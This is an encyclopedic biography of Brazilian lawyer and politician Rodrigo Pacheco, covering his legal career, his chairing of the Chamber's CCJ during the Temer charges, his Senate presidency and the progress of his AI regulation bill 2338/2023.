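# Rodrigo Pacheco: Brazilian lawyer, legislator, Senate president and author of the Senate's AI bill

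## Criminal lawyer and federal deputy, to 2018

Rodrigo Otavio Soares Pacheco (born 3 November 1976) is a Brazilian lawyer and former legislator who sits on the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the nine-member body that audits federal spending. He took office there on 30 September 2026, according to Crítica's *Rodrigo Pacheco toma posse como ministro do TCU* (2026). He previously served four years in the lower house of Congress and more than seven in the Senate, which he led from 2021 to 2025. He is the author of Bill 2338/2023, the Senate's proposed law on artificial intelligence.

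### How Congress makes a law

Brazil's National Congress consists of the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. Voters in each state elect the Chamber's 513 members by proportional representation for four-year terms. The Senate has 81 members, three for each of the 26 states and three for the Federal District, who serve eight-year terms. Senate elections take place every four years, with each state filling one seat in one election and two in the next.

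A bill starts in one house and goes first to the committees that deal with its subject. The committee's chair assigns it to a rapporteur (*relator*), a member who studies it and writes a report for or against. The rapporteur may also propose a substitute that replaces the bill's whole text. Because the committee votes on the rapporteur's report, the choice of rapporteur can matter as much as who wrote the bill. Each house also has a Constitution and Justice Committee (CCJ), which checks whether most bills are constitutional. Some bills are decided in committee, while contentious ones usually go to a vote of the full house.

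The second house then reviews the bill the first has approved. If it accepts the bill unchanged, the bill goes to the president of the Republic, who has fifteen working days to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house. If the second house amends the bill, the amendments return to the first house, which decides whether to keep them. Ordinary bills have no deadline in the second house and can wait there for years.

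### Legal training and practice

Pacheco comes from Porto Velho, capital of the Amazonian state of Rondônia, but grew up in Minas Gerais, in the town of Passos and the state capital, Belo Horizonte. He earned his law degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) in 2000, then specialised in economic criminal law, which covers offences such as money laundering and financial fraud, at the Brazilian Institute of Criminal Sciences. These details come from *Laudatio para a investidura de Doctor Honoris Causa* (2024), the speech given when IDP, a law school in Brasília, awarded him an honorary doctorate. The speech is reliable enough on dates and degrees, but less reliable on his merits.

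Pacheco worked as a criminal lawyer, though some English-language accounts mistakenly give his field as criminal prosecution. *Senado aprova ex-presidente Rodrigo Pacheco para o TCU* (2026), from the Senate's news service, calls him an *advogado criminalista*, a lawyer in private practice who takes criminal cases, usually for the defence. Brazilian prosecutors are career officials recruited by competitive examination, and the constitution forbids them to practise as lawyers. Pacheco was once an intern at the Minas Gerais prosecution service, according to Agência Minas' *Governador participa de homenagem do MPMG ao senador Rodrigo Pacheco*, a state government report on a ceremony in his honour. Such internships are a common part of a Brazilian legal education.

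His practice is harder to describe, because the IDP speech covers almost twenty-five years of professional life in a single paragraph and names no firm or client. AS/COA's *Rodrigo Pacheco*, a profile by a New York forum on Latin American business and policy, gives no more detail. Both cover much more fully his rise in the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB), to which every practising lawyer must belong.

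The OAB has unusual political weight for a professional regulator because its Federal Council can challenge the constitutionality of laws directly before the Supreme Court. Pacheco sat on that council from 2013 to 2015. AS/COA describes him as its youngest member in those years. IDP describes him as the youngest lawyer ever to become a federal councillor, which is a broader and less safe claim. He chaired the OAB's national commission for early-career lawyers and, at another time, a commission on the defence of lawyers' prerogatives. Such commissions handle complaints from lawyers who say a judge or police officer has denied them their statutory rights, which include speaking privately with a client in custody and consulting case files. He also served on the Minas Gerais council on criminology and criminal policy.

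### Election to the Chamber and first votes

Pacheco had joined the Party of the Brazilian Democratic Movement (PMDB) in 2010. It was a large centrist party with strong regional machines and a loose ideology. It took part in most governments of the period, including that of President Dilma Rousseff of the Workers' Party (PT), whose vice-president, Michel Temer, was from the PMDB. Pacheco was elected to the Chamber of Deputies in October 2014 and took office in February 2015, before his term on the OAB's council ended.

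By then the alliance between the two parties was breaking down. On 17 April 2016 the Chamber voted 367 to 137 to send Rousseff to trial in the Senate on charges that she had broken budget law. Pacheco voted with the majority. The Senate suspended her in May and removed her in August, and Temer became president. In October Pacheco ran for mayor of Belo Horizonte. He came third, with about a tenth of the vote, behind João Leite and the eventual winner, Alexandre Kalil, and remained a federal deputy.

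He also supported the labour reform that the Chamber approved in April 2017 by 296 votes to 177. The reform let collective agreements between unions and employers override the labour code on many points, and it ended the compulsory union contribution. The reform and the constitutional cap on federal spending formed the core of Temer's economic programme. IDP says Pacheco also took part in the debate on the cap. Until the middle of 2017, he sided with Temer on the main votes.

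### Chair of the CCJ and the charges against Temer

Pacheco became chair of the Chamber's CCJ in 2017, after coordinating the PMDB's members on the committee and serving as its vice-chair. AS/COA notes that no newly elected deputy had chaired the committee before.

On 26 June 2017 the prosecutor-general, Rodrigo Janot, charged Temer with passive corruption, the taking or soliciting of a bribe by an official, in a case involving the meatpacking company JBS. Congresso em Foco's *Peemedebista Sérgio Zveiter é escolhido relator da denúncia de corrupção passiva* (2017) reported that it was the first such charge against a sitting Brazilian head of state. Under Article 86 of the constitution, the Supreme Court can try a president for a common crime only if two-thirds of the Chamber, 342 deputies, agree. The court sent the charge to the Chamber, where the CCJ had to make a recommendation before the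 full house voted. If the deputies had agreed and the court had accepted the charge, Temer would have had to step aside for up to 180 days. The Chamber's president, Rodrigo Maia of the Democrats (DEM), would have taken his place because the vice-presidency was vacant.

Pacheco's first task as chair was to name a rapporteur, a choice that might decide the result. Citing a count by Temer's organisers, Congresso em Foco put the government's firm support at 30 of the committee's 66 members, with the other 36 yet to declare for him. On 4 July Pacheco chose Sergio Zveiter, a deputy from Rio de Janeiro and former head of the state's OAB. Zveiter belonged to Temer's party, the PMDB, but he had shown in 2013 that he would recommend against a colleague, when as rapporteur he backed the removal of Natan Donadon, a deputy from Rondônia, from his seat. He was also an old friend of Maia, who stood to gain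 most from Temer's suspension, as Congresso em Foco pointed out on the morning Zveiter was due to report.

By that morning the presidential palace expected the report to go against it, and on 10 July Zveiter told the committee that the charge should go forward. Brito (2017), in *Lower house rapporteur says charges against Temer admissible*, quoted his view that "the accusation is not fanciful". Zveiter addressed the threshold for a trial and left guilt for the court to decide. He argued that there were signs of a crime and of who had committed it, and Congresso em Foco reported him as saying that for the moment these were serious enough to justify receiving the charge. The government's supporters now had to explain a hostile report by a member of the president's own party, the PMDB. Congresso em Foco read the report as a sign of dissent within the party.

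The opposition had little cause to complain of Zveiter, but it objected to Pacheco's handling of procedure. On 6 July he had rejected requests to have Janot argue for the charge before the committee, although party leaders had agreed that Temer's lawyers could speak against it. Pacheco said the CCJ must not become a stage for taking evidence, and the opposition announced that it would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Congresso em Foco (2017). There is a case for his ruling, since the committee was deciding whether to permit a prosecution and Janot had already set out his reasons in writing, but it meant that only Temer's side had an advocate there in person.

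The transcript of the 10 July meeting shows the ill feeling (Câmara dos Deputados, 2017). Before Zveiter could begin, the PT deputy Erika Kokay insisted that her side's request for a reading of the minutes was still open. Another deputy, Major Olimpio, asked whether it had lost *pelo tapetão*, football slang for a match decided by a tribunal rather than on the pitch. Pacheco asked for calm, greeted the members, and invited Zveiter and Temer's defence lawyer, Antônio Cláudio Mariz de Oliveira, to sit at the table.

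On 13 July the committee rejected Zveiter's report by 40 votes to 25. Congresso em Foco reported that the government had prepared for the vote by releasing money for deputies' budget amendments and having committee members replaced. Pacheco then appointed Paulo Abi-Ackel, a deputy for Minas Gerais from the Brazilian Social Democracy Party (PSDB), to write a new report. This appointment reveals less about Pacheco than the first, because the new rapporteur's job, as Congresso em Foco explained, was to set out the view that had just won. Little more than an hour after the first vote, the committee voted 41 to 24 to approve Abi-Ackel's recommendation against the charge.

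The full Chamber followed on 2 August, when 263 deputies voted to block the case and 227 to let it proceed. Pacheco abstained, which suited a chair who wanted to look neutral. But abstaining helped Temer, because Janot's side needed 342 votes in favour.

In September, Janot charged Temer a second time, along with two of his ministers, now for obstruction of justice and criminal organisation. Pacheco had to work out a timetable for three separate defences. Congresso em Foco reported that he read the rules as starting the ten sittings allowed for the defence only once all three men had received notice, and the committee's own five sittings only once the last defence had arrived.

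Pacheco chose another PSDB deputy from Minas Gerais, Bonifácio de Andrada, as rapporteur. The PSDB, which was divided over whether to stay with Temer, had asked him not to pick one of its members. Pacheco replied that the choice was his and that he had based it on legal knowledge, independence and seriousness. He told Congresso em Foco that the party's internal difficulties were less important than the matter at hand. Andrada recommended that the Chamber refuse permission. The committee agreed, and the full house did too on 25 October, by 251 votes to 233.

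Pacheco's record in these months is mixed, although IDP's speech presents it as proof of his impartiality. To his credit, he gave the first and more dangerous charge to Zveiter, which a chair who wanted only to protect the president would probably not have done. Zveiter's report embarrassed the government and forced it to change the committee's membership to win. But Pacheco's ruling on Janot favoured the defence, and the rapporteur he chose for the second charge gave Temer no such trouble.

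### From the MDB to the DEM, and the 2018 election

The PMDB went back to its older name, the MDB, at the end of 2017. A few months later Pacheco left it for Rodrigo Maia's party, the DEM, which was smaller and further to the right. According to AS/COA, he also became the DEM's president in Minas Gerais. He initially planned to run for governor, but in August 2018 he decided to run for the Senate instead. He did so in alliance with the PSDB's candidate for governor, Antonio Anastasia, who as a senator had been rapporteur in Rousseff's impeachment trial.

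Rousseff was also in the race. When the Senate removed her in 2016, it voted separately against barring her from public office. She ran in Minas Gerais, the state where she was born, and led the polls for much of the campaign.

Two seats were open, and each voter had two votes. On 7 October Pacheco came first with 3,616,864 votes, just ahead of the journalist Carlos Viana, who took the other seat with about 3.57 million. Rousseff finished fourth with about 2.7 million.

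## Senator and Senate president, 2019 to February 2025

Pacheco entered the Senate in February 2019 and led the DEM's senators for his first two years. A party leader speaks for the group in debates, names its members to committees and discusses the voting agenda with the other leaders. He was also rapporteur for the 2020 reform of bankruptcy law, but his best-known bill from this period was about football.

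Most Brazilian clubs were non-profit associations whose members elected the club's president. They could not sell shares, and many owed large sums in taxes and wages. Bill 5516/2019 created a special type of company for them, the *Sociedade Anônima do Futebol* (SAF). A club could convert itself into a SAF, or keep the association and move only its football department, including the players' contracts and the club's place in competitions, into a new company. It could then sell shares in that company to an investor. The association kept a special class of share that let it veto any change to the club's name, crest, colours or home city, however small its stake.

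Old debts generally stayed with the association. To pay them off, the company had to give the association 20 per cent of its monthly revenue, and the association had to add half of any dividends it received. As long as these payments continued, creditors could not seize the company's assets. The bill became law in August 2021, and that December the former striker Ronaldo agreed to buy control of Cruzeiro, one of Belo Horizonte's two biggest clubs. The law attracted investors but did not ensure that they were reliable. In 2024 a court in Rio de Janeiro took control of Vasco da Gama's company away from its American owner, 777 Partners.

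### What the Senate president controls

Senators elect their president by secret ballot for a two-year term. The Senate president also chairs joint sessions of Congress, which vote on the budget and on presidential vetoes, and is third in the line of succession to the president of the Republic.

The Senate president decides which bills reach the full Senate and when, but committee chairs control their own agendas. In 2021 Pacheco said that setting the Senate's agenda was the president's prerogative, but that the president should share it with party leaders at weekly meetings. That year Davi Alcolumbre, a DEM senator from Amapá who was Pacheco's predecessor and chaired the Constitution and Justice Committee (CCJ), made Supreme Court nominee André Mendonça wait months for a hearing. Congresso em Foco reported that the hearing took place only after Pacheco promised three days of sittings to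 clear every pending nomination.

The president can also set up temporary committees, as Pacheco did for artificial intelligence in August 2023. The constitution, however, gives the minority a right to committees of inquiry. If a third of the senators (27 of 81) sign a request that names a specific fact and a time limit, the inquiry should go ahead. But the committee does not exist until the president reads the request out in the chamber, so the president can delay it.

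Only the Senate can remove a Supreme Court justice. Under a 1950 law any citizen could ask it to do so, and in practice the Senate president decided whether to advance the request, reject it or leave it undecided. No Senate president had ever let one proceed to a trial.

### The 2021 election

Alcolumbre wanted a second term, but in December 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not succeed himself within the same four-year legislature, so he picked Pacheco to run instead. Agência Brasil's *Brazil's lower house and Senate have new leaders* (2021) attributed the breadth of Pacheco's support to Alcolumbre's contacts. Alcolumbre was close to the right-wing president, Jair Bolsonaro, and on good terms with opposition parties such as the PT. The PT also had practical reasons to back Pacheco. Its senator Humberto Costa told Congresso em Foco that it could expect two committee chairs and a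 seat on the Senate's governing board, though the parties had not settled the details.

His main opponent was Simone Tebet of the MDB, who chaired the CCJ and had helped pass Bolsonaro's 2019 pension reform. Bolsonaro preferred Pacheco even though he had voted with the government less often than Tebet, according to Congresso em Foco's *Candidato de Bolsonaro vota menos com o governo do que rival* (2021). Tebet also lost the support of much of her own party. Senator Jorge Kajuru blamed Alcolumbre for offering the MDB the Senate's vice-presidency, which Veneziano Vital do Rêgo of the MDB later won.

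Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2021) records a harsh debate before the ballot. Kajuru called Alcolumbre Bolsonaro's "luxury office boy", accused him of shelving inquiries and impeachment requests, and predicted that Pacheco would be the same. Major Olimpio, who had moved from the Chamber to the Senate, said he could not understand a "*bolso-petista*" alliance between Bolsonaro and the PT. Both men withdrew in Tebet's favour. Pacheco replied that more than ten parties, from right to left, backed him, and that helping a government to govern did not mean obeying it. He won by 57 votes to 21.

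### Vaccines and the Covid-19 inquiry

More than 220,000 Brazilians had died of Covid-19 by then, and the country was short of vaccines. Pfizer and Janssen wanted the buyer to accept liability for adverse effects, and Bolsonaro's government had balked at the condition. Pacheco's Bill 534/2021 allowed the federal, state and municipal governments to take on that liability, and to insure themselves against it, for any vaccine that the health regulator, Anvisa, had authorised, even if only for emergency use. The bill also let companies buy vaccines, but they had to donate every dose to the public health system until it had vaccinated the priority groups, and half after that. Bolsonaro signed the bill on 10 March 2021, and the government signed a contract with Pfizer later that month.

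Pacheco was much slower to act on the government's handling of the pandemic. In February Randolfe Rodrigues, an opposition senator from Amapá, had filed a request for an inquiry with more than the 27 signatures required. Pacheco left it pending for two months. He argued that senators, who were mostly working remotely, should concentrate on vaccines and hospital beds, and that an inquiry at the height of the pandemic would become a platform for the 2022 election. His critics answered that he had no say in the timing under the constitution. On 8 April Justice Luís Roberto Barroso agreed with them and ordered him to create the committee, and the full court upheld the order. Pacheco disagreed with it but complied within days.

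Bolsonaro also telephoned Kajuru and urged him to press for the impeachment of justices so that the court would back down. Kajuru published the conversation. The committee sat for about six months, and in October it recommended charges against 80 people and companies, including Bolsonaro. Congresso em Foco recorded one intervention by Pacheco at the end, when he called the late addition of Luis Carlos Heinze, a pro-government senator, to the list an "excess", and the committee removed Heinze's name.

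The inquiry's rapporteur, Renan Calheiros, thanked Pacheco in 2026 for his "support and backing", Senado Notícias reported. Pacheco deserved the thanks for the months after the court's order, but not for the two months before it, when his critics had the better legal argument. He also did not change his view of election-year inquiries. When he sought re-election in 2023, he listed among his achievements that he had shelved inquiries he said would have contaminated the 2022 campaign.

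### Bolsonaro's request to impeach a justice

In August 2021 Justice Alexandre de Moraes had the former deputy Roberto Jefferson, an ally of Bolsonaro, arrested on suspicion of taking part in an online campaign against democratic institutions. Bolsonaro responded by asking the Senate to impeach Moraes, in a request that he alone signed. He argued that he had only exercised his freedom of thought and taken part in political debate.

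Pacheco rejected the impeachment request within five days. He said the 1950 law had an exhaustive list of grounds for removing a justice, and that impeachment was too serious a rupture to trivialise. He also hoped the decision would help restore relations between the branches of government. The OAB also thought the request was baseless.

Pacheco's handling of the other requests is harder to defend. Eduardo Girão, a conservative senator from Ceará, said in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) that about 60 had reached the Senate in recent years and that the full house had voted on none. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), Kajuru, by then an admirer of Pacheco, told the Senate that it would have lost such a vote and been humiliated. Girão answered that even a lost vote would have shown voters where each senator stood, and he called the failure to hold one a failure of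 Pacheco's presidency. Pacheco's legal reasons were enough to dismiss Bolsonaro's request, which attacked a judge for his rulings, but they do not explain why dozens of others were left undecided. Kajuru's defence relied on the likely result of a vote rather than on law.

Pacheco tried to change the rules by setting up a commission of jurists in 2022 to update the 1950 law. He explained this step in a speech listed in the contents of *Ecos da Democracia* (Pacheco, 2024). He presented the commission's draft as a bill in 2023, but the Senate had not passed it when his presidency ended.

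Pacheco also blocked Bolsonaro's attempt to restrict social networks' power to remove posts and accounts. In September 2021 Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect as law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. Pacheco sent it back without a vote, arguing that a decree could not regulate the rights involved.

### The PSD and the presidential bid

In October 2021 Pacheco left the DEM, which was about to form União Brasil by merging with the PSL, the party for which Bolsonaro had won the presidency in 2018. He joined the Social Democratic Party (PSD), a centrist party unrelated to the PSDB. The PSD's leader, Gilberto Kassab, wanted him as a presidential candidate who could appeal to voters tired of both Bolsonaro and the PT's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, but Pacheco stayed at around 1 per cent in the polls. On 9 March 2022 he told the Senate that he would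 not run, because its presidency needed his full attention. Lula narrowly beat Bolsonaro that October. Pacheco went to the electoral court on the night of the count and promised that Congress would respect the result.

### The attacks of 8 January 2023

A week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters broke into and ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Pacheco was abroad. Eduardo Braga, the MDB's leader, later recalled that when he telephoned Pacheco, Pacheco told him that Veneziano, the Senate's vice-president, would take every measure needed. Two days after the attack, the Senate approved Lula's decree placing security in the capital under federal control. Back in Brazil, Pacheco asked the prosecutor-general to charge people the Senate's police had identified among the invaders. He later created a Committee for the Defence of Democracy.

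His critics on the right mostly condemned the violence but objected to the response. Girão complained that the authorities were blocking bank accounts and taking down social-media profiles without due process, and the critics wanted a Senate president who would confront the Supreme Court about it. The opposition had also gathered signatures for a joint congressional inquiry, which it hoped would examine the new government's failure to stop the attack. When Pacheco postponed the session at which he was due to read the request, his opponents accused him of stalling again and giving the government time to talk signatories into withdrawing. He created the committee of inquiry on 26 April 2023, this time without a court order.

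### The 2023 election

Pacheco could stand again in February 2023 because a new legislature had begun. His rival was Rogério Marinho, a former minister under Bolsonaro and a member of his Liberal Party (PL). Pacheco now had the support of Lula's government, the PT, the PSD and most of the MDB, Tebet's old party. Marinho had the support of the PL and of the Progressistas and Republicanos, which had both backed Pacheco in 2021.

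In 2021 Pacheco had been acceptable to both Bolsonaro and the PT, since neither knew which of them he would cause trouble for. Two years later, Bolsonaro's allies could hold the rejected impeachment request and Pacheco's defence of electronic voting against him. For Lula's government, less than a month after the attacks, the same record counted in his favour. Pacheco denied that he had been hostile to Bolsonaro. He challenged anyone from the old government to give a single reason for calling him hostile, and pointed to the welfare increases and fuel-price measures that the Senate had passed in 2022.

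Marinho's most concrete complaint was that the Senate's CCJ had held only 6 ordinary meetings in 2022, against 61 for the Chamber's, and that Pacheco had let bills go straight to the full Senate with hurried reports. He also warned that Pacheco and Alcolumbre meant to alternate as president until they had held the office for ten years between them. According to Correio Braziliense (2023), Marinho avoided mentioning Bolsonaro in his speech, despite Bolsonaro's support, and blamed the government's lobbying after he lost. Pacheco won by 49 votes to 32.

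### Limiting single-justice rulings

In his 2023 campaign speech, Pacheco offered the Supreme Court's critics legislation rather than impeachment. He said the Senate should legislate on rulings by single justices if they were a problem, and likewise on the court's jurisdiction and fixed terms for justices.

In November the Senate passed a constitutional amendment limiting single-justice rulings by 52 votes to 18, three more than the required 49. It would stop one justice from suspending nationwide a law or an act of the president of the Republic or the head of either house. The court would have to decide as a body, except in urgent cases during its recess. The opposition led the effort, but Lula's leader in the Senate, Jaques Wagner, also voted for it.

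Pacheco called the measure "purely technical". He argued that because the constitution already required a majority of the court to strike down a law, one justice should not be able to achieve the same result alone. Barroso, by then president of the court, said the changes were unnecessary, Congresso em Foco reported. The court had already changed its rules in December 2022 so that urgent single-justice orders went promptly to the other justices for confirmation. But the court can rewrite its own rules at any time, while an amendment would bind it. Pacheco said that members of the court had attacked him gratuitously. He denied wanting to retaliate, though he had experienced the effects of a single-justice order when Barroso first ruled on the Covid-19 inquiry. The Chamber's CCJ cleared the amendment in October 2024, but the full Chamber had not voted on it when Pacheco's term ended.

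Relations with Lula were easier. The Senate passed the government's new fiscal rules and, at the end of 2023, a tax reform that Congress had debated for decades. Pacheco still occasionally used his powers against the government. In June 2024 he returned part of a provisional measure that limited companies' use of tax credits.

### State debt and the Civil Code

Several Brazilian states owe the federal government more than they can comfortably repay, and Minas Gerais, which owed roughly R$165 billion, was among the worst off. Pacheco's Bill 121/2024, with Alcolumbre as rapporteur, let states spread their debts over 30 years. It also cut the interest from 4 per cent above inflation to between 0 and 2 per cent. To earn the lower rates, a state could hand over assets such as public companies, invest part of the savings in areas such as technical education and policing, and pay into a fund for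 all the states. Lula signed the bill in January 2025, with some vetoes. The objection is that it is unfair, because the federal government gives up income and most of the relief goes to the four states that hold about nine-tenths of the debt. Minas Gerais is one of them, and colleagues were already urging Pacheco to run for governor there.

His largest project outside AI was a revision of the Civil Code, the 2002 law that governs contracts, property, families, inheritance and liability between private parties. In 2023 he appointed a commission of jurists, separate from the one on AI, to draft it. According to *O Livro de Direito Digital na reforma do Código Civil* (Menna Barreto, 2026), after eight months the commission proposed changing or revoking 897 articles and adding 300. Pacheco presented the draft as Bill 4/2025, which the Senate read on 3 February 2025, two days after he left its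 presidency.

The bill includes a new book of 89 articles on "digital civil law", which covers matters such as online contracts, electronic signatures and what happens to a person's digital assets after death. A short chapter on AI would give people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. It would also require anyone using AI to recreate a living or dead person's image to get consent from that person or the heirs. These rules govern private relations, whereas Bill 2338/2023 regulates the AI systems themselves. Sêco and Divino (2026) argue in *Admirável Novo Livro de Direito Civil Digital* that the digital book weakens the code's legal technique and its coherence as a system.

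Conservatives have focused on family law. Desideri (2026), in *Novo Código Civil é bomba contra família*, warned that the bill redefines the family and that Alcolumbre might rush it through. Senado Notícias (2026), the Senate's news service, rejected the charge of haste in *É falso que Senado esteja votando às pressas a reforma do Código*, and the bill's timeline supports the denial. A temporary committee, which Pacheco chaired from September 2025, had held 16 public hearings by mid-May 2026 and received 893 amendments by the end of June, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4, de 2025* (2025). Carvalho (2026) reported in *Senado retoma discussão do PL do Código Civil com Efraim na presidência* that the committee then did not meet again until November, when Senator Efraim Filho was in the chair.

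According to Senado Notícias' *Comissão define próximos passos para análise da reforma do Código Civil* (2026), the committee met on 18 November 2026 to discuss a new timetable, under which partial reports would be due by the end of January and the final report would be voted on in the first half of 2027. The bill has therefore not yet passed the Senate, and the Chamber would still have to consider it.

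### The handover to Alcolumbre

Pacheco could not seek a third term in 2025, and he chose Alcolumbre to succeed him. Omar Aziz, the PSD's leader, told the Senate on 1 February that respect for Pacheco's choice had been the main argument for the party's unanimous support. Lula's government and Bolsonaro also backed Alcolumbre. Carlos Portinho, the PL's leader, said Bolsonaro had conducted the talks himself. In return for its support, the PL was to have the first vice-presidency and the chairs of the infrastructure and public security committees. Magno Malta, a PL senator who refused to follow the party, said Alcolumbre already had the votes and the party had decided to take its share of the posts.

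Girão asked for an open ballot and reminded Pacheco that he had shown his own vote in 2019, but the vote stayed secret. Brasil de Fato reported that Alcolumbre won 73 of the 81 votes and that his two remaining opponents, Girão and the former astronaut Marcos Pontes, took four each. Marinho's party had helped bring about the alternation he predicted in 2023.

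## How AI regulation became a priority, 2022 to 2024

The Senate already had three main bills on AI when Pacheco took up the subject. Styvenson Valentim, a senator from Rio Grande do Norte, had proposed principles for the use of AI in Bill 5051/2019. Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, the Senate's vice-president, had written Bill 872/2021. Bill 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was the furthest along, having passed the Chamber of Deputies in September 2021.

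All three bills were short and consisted mainly of principles such as transparency and non-discrimination. Bill 21/2020 left most of the detail to the regulators of each sector. It also made liability depend on fault, so a person harmed by an AI system would usually have had to prove that the company behind it was negligent. This approach suited companies that feared heavy rules for a young technology, but many legal scholars and digital-rights groups thought it gave people little they could enforce.

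### The Commission of Jurists

In February 2022 Pacheco set up the Commission of Jurists, a group of 18 legal specialists, to draft a substitute text for the three bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional cases, chaired the commission. Its rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection specialist at the University of Brasília. The commission started work on 30 March 2022 and approved its report on 6 December, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023). It held 12 public hearings, by Pacheco's later count.

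The jurists wrote the bill, but Pacheco is its formal author because outside experts cannot present a bill and a senator had to adopt their draft. He did the same with the drafts on impeachment and the Civil Code. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, dates the filing to 3 May 2023.

Filing a new bill also gave the Senate the last word on amendments. The Chamber of Deputies would have had the last word if the Senate had put the jurists' text into Bill 21/2020, which began in the Chamber.

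### What the 2023 bill required

The bill set stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. The jurists drew on the AI Act that the European Union was negotiating, which took a similar approach.

The bill banned three uses of AI as excessive risks. It prohibited using subliminal techniques to steer people into behaviour dangerous to their health or safety, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children to the same end. It also barred public authorities from scoring citizens on their social behaviour or personality and using the scores unfairly to decide who received goods, services or benefits. Police could use continuous facial recognition in public places only if a separate federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it, for instance to find a missing person.

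The bill also listed high-risk uses, a tier below the banned ones. These included recruitment, education, credit, health care, access to public services, the courts, policing, border control and self-driving vehicles. Systems outside the list were subject to lighter requirements, mostly on transparency, data handling and security.

The bill gave rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk. People could learn in advance that they were dealing with AI, ask for an explanation of a decision and challenge it if it seriously affected them. They also had rights to human involvement, privacy and protection from discrimination. The federal government would choose an authority to enforce the law. That authority could add uses to the high-risk list, suspend a system, and fine a company up to 2 per cent of its Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation.

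Suppose a retailer buys a program that ranks job applications and rejects the lowest. The supplier must make a preliminary assessment of its risk before selling it. Recruitment is on the bill's list of high-risk uses, so the program is high-risk. The supplier and the retailer must then document how it works, keep automatic logs, test its reliability and check its data for bias. A program trained on the retailer's past hires, for example, may mark women down if the retailer mostly hired men. Someone at the retailer must be able to understand the rankings and overrule them. A separate algorithmic impact assessment must set out the known risks and the steps taken against them, and its conclusions become public, apart from trade secrets.

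A rejected candidate could ask why the program had ranked her low and would normally get an answer within 15 days. She could contest the result and ask for a person to review it. If the program had caused her a loss, she would not have to prove negligence, because the bill reversed Bill 21/2020's position on liability and made suppliers and users of high-risk systems strictly liable.

### The CTIA and the missed April deadline

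Pacheco next asked for a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine his bill together with the older ones. The Senate approved his request on 15 August 2023 and gave the committee 13 members and 120 days. Two days later the members elected Carlos Viana, who had won the other Minas Gerais seat in 2018, as chair. Viana named Eduardo Gomes of Tocantins as rapporteur, which put him in charge of the text. Gomes belonged to the PL, the main opposition party, and had been Bolsonaro's leader in Congress.

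The CTIA held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November. At the first, five legal scholars discussed the jurists' report. Correio Braziliense's *IA ganha destaque no debate do Congresso* (2024) reported that in January 2024 Pacheco promised a Senate vote by April, so that the rules could first be used in that year's municipal elections. This plan was doubtful from the start, because the elections were in October and the bill as filed would have taken effect a year after publication. The electoral court acted before the Senate did, banning deepfakes from campaigns in February and requiring candidates to label content made with AI.

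The committee did not vote in April, and Gomes delivered his formal report only on 7 June. The committee cancelled its meeting on 12 June. On 18 June members asked for more time to study the text and approved another round of hearings. Gomes read out a new version on 4 July. The committee postponed the vote five days later, after Marcos Rogério, a PL senator from Rondônia, asked for a delay. It held one more hearing in September, on self-regulation by companies, and Gomes did not present his next version until 28 November, after the municipal elections.

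Brasil de Fato blamed the delay on lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and on resistance from the right. These probably explain most of the delay, but allies of the government also wanted changes. Between 11 June and 11 July alone, senators filed 139 amendments, including some from the PT. The Senate extended the committee's term four times, according to the PT's Humberto Costa. Pacheco could decide when the bill reached the full Senate, but the date he had promised depended on the committee, and Viana controlled its agenda.

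Viana later thanked Pacheco for personally stepping in several times to seek a consensus, according to the CTIA transcript of 5 December (Senado Federal, 2024). The committee finally approved Gomes's substitute text that day without a recorded vote.

### What the substitute text changed

Gomes kept the risk-based structure but eased the requirements for most companies. He made the preliminary assessment, which the 2023 bill had required of every supplier, a recommended practice. He also shortened the list of rights that applied to all systems and gave the fuller rights only to people affected by high-risk ones. He removed the strict liability rule, leaving courts to apply the Consumer Code and the Civil Code. In the retailer's case, recruitment remained high-risk and the candidate could still ask for an explanation and a human review, but the bill no longer guaranteed that she would not have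 to prove fault.

Elsewhere the text became stricter. It banned autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime, as Vilela noted. It also banned systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material, and set specific duties for developers of general-purpose and generative AI whose systems posed a systemic risk.

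The hardest bargaining was over social networks. Earlier versions of the bill had classified large platforms' systems for selecting and spreading content as high-risk, and had required AI developers to protect "information integrity". Conservatives feared that a regulator could use these clauses to control political speech. Marcos Rogério negotiated for the opposition, and Gomes removed the disputed passages, which Brasil de Fato described as a concession to reach an agreement between government and opposition. The bill still defined information integrity and included it as a general principle, but attached few duties to it.

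Humberto Costa tried to restore the clauses on the floor. Gomes answered that the platform category was too generic and could harm freedom of expression. His criticism of the drafting was reasonable, since a phrase that covered all content ranking would also apply to a newspaper's website. But the deal removed the category altogether, although a narrower definition might have met his objection.

The CNI, Google and Meta also resisted the bill as a whole, according to Brasil de Fato. Their allies in the Senate warned of high compliance costs and investment lost to countries with looser rules. Gomes had moved most of the duties onto high-risk systems, but he refused to exempt systems that companies used only for internal processes, because even those affect people indirectly. An internal program might, for example, assign shifts or flag employees for dismissal.

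Artists and publishers wanted payment for the use of their works in training AI. The 2023 bill had only a narrow copyright clause, which let research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries copy works for data mining. In April 2024 a group of broadcasters, newspapers, record companies and music-rights bodies asked for more protection, and in July the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat spoke at a CTIA hearing. Gomes's text required developers to disclose the protected works used in training, let owners refuse that use, and provided for payment when it was commercial.

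Eduardo Girão called this the most restrictive copyright regime in any such law and said it prohibited the mining of public data, which medical research relies on. He exaggerated, since non-commercial research institutions kept an exemption. His complaint that developers could not identify every work in their training data was stronger, because a large model learns from billions of texts and images, many with no clear owner. Costa had argued earlier in the debate that creative work is the industry's main raw material and that any other industry pays for its inputs. That argument establishes that developers should pay, but it doesn't explain how they could find everyone they owed.

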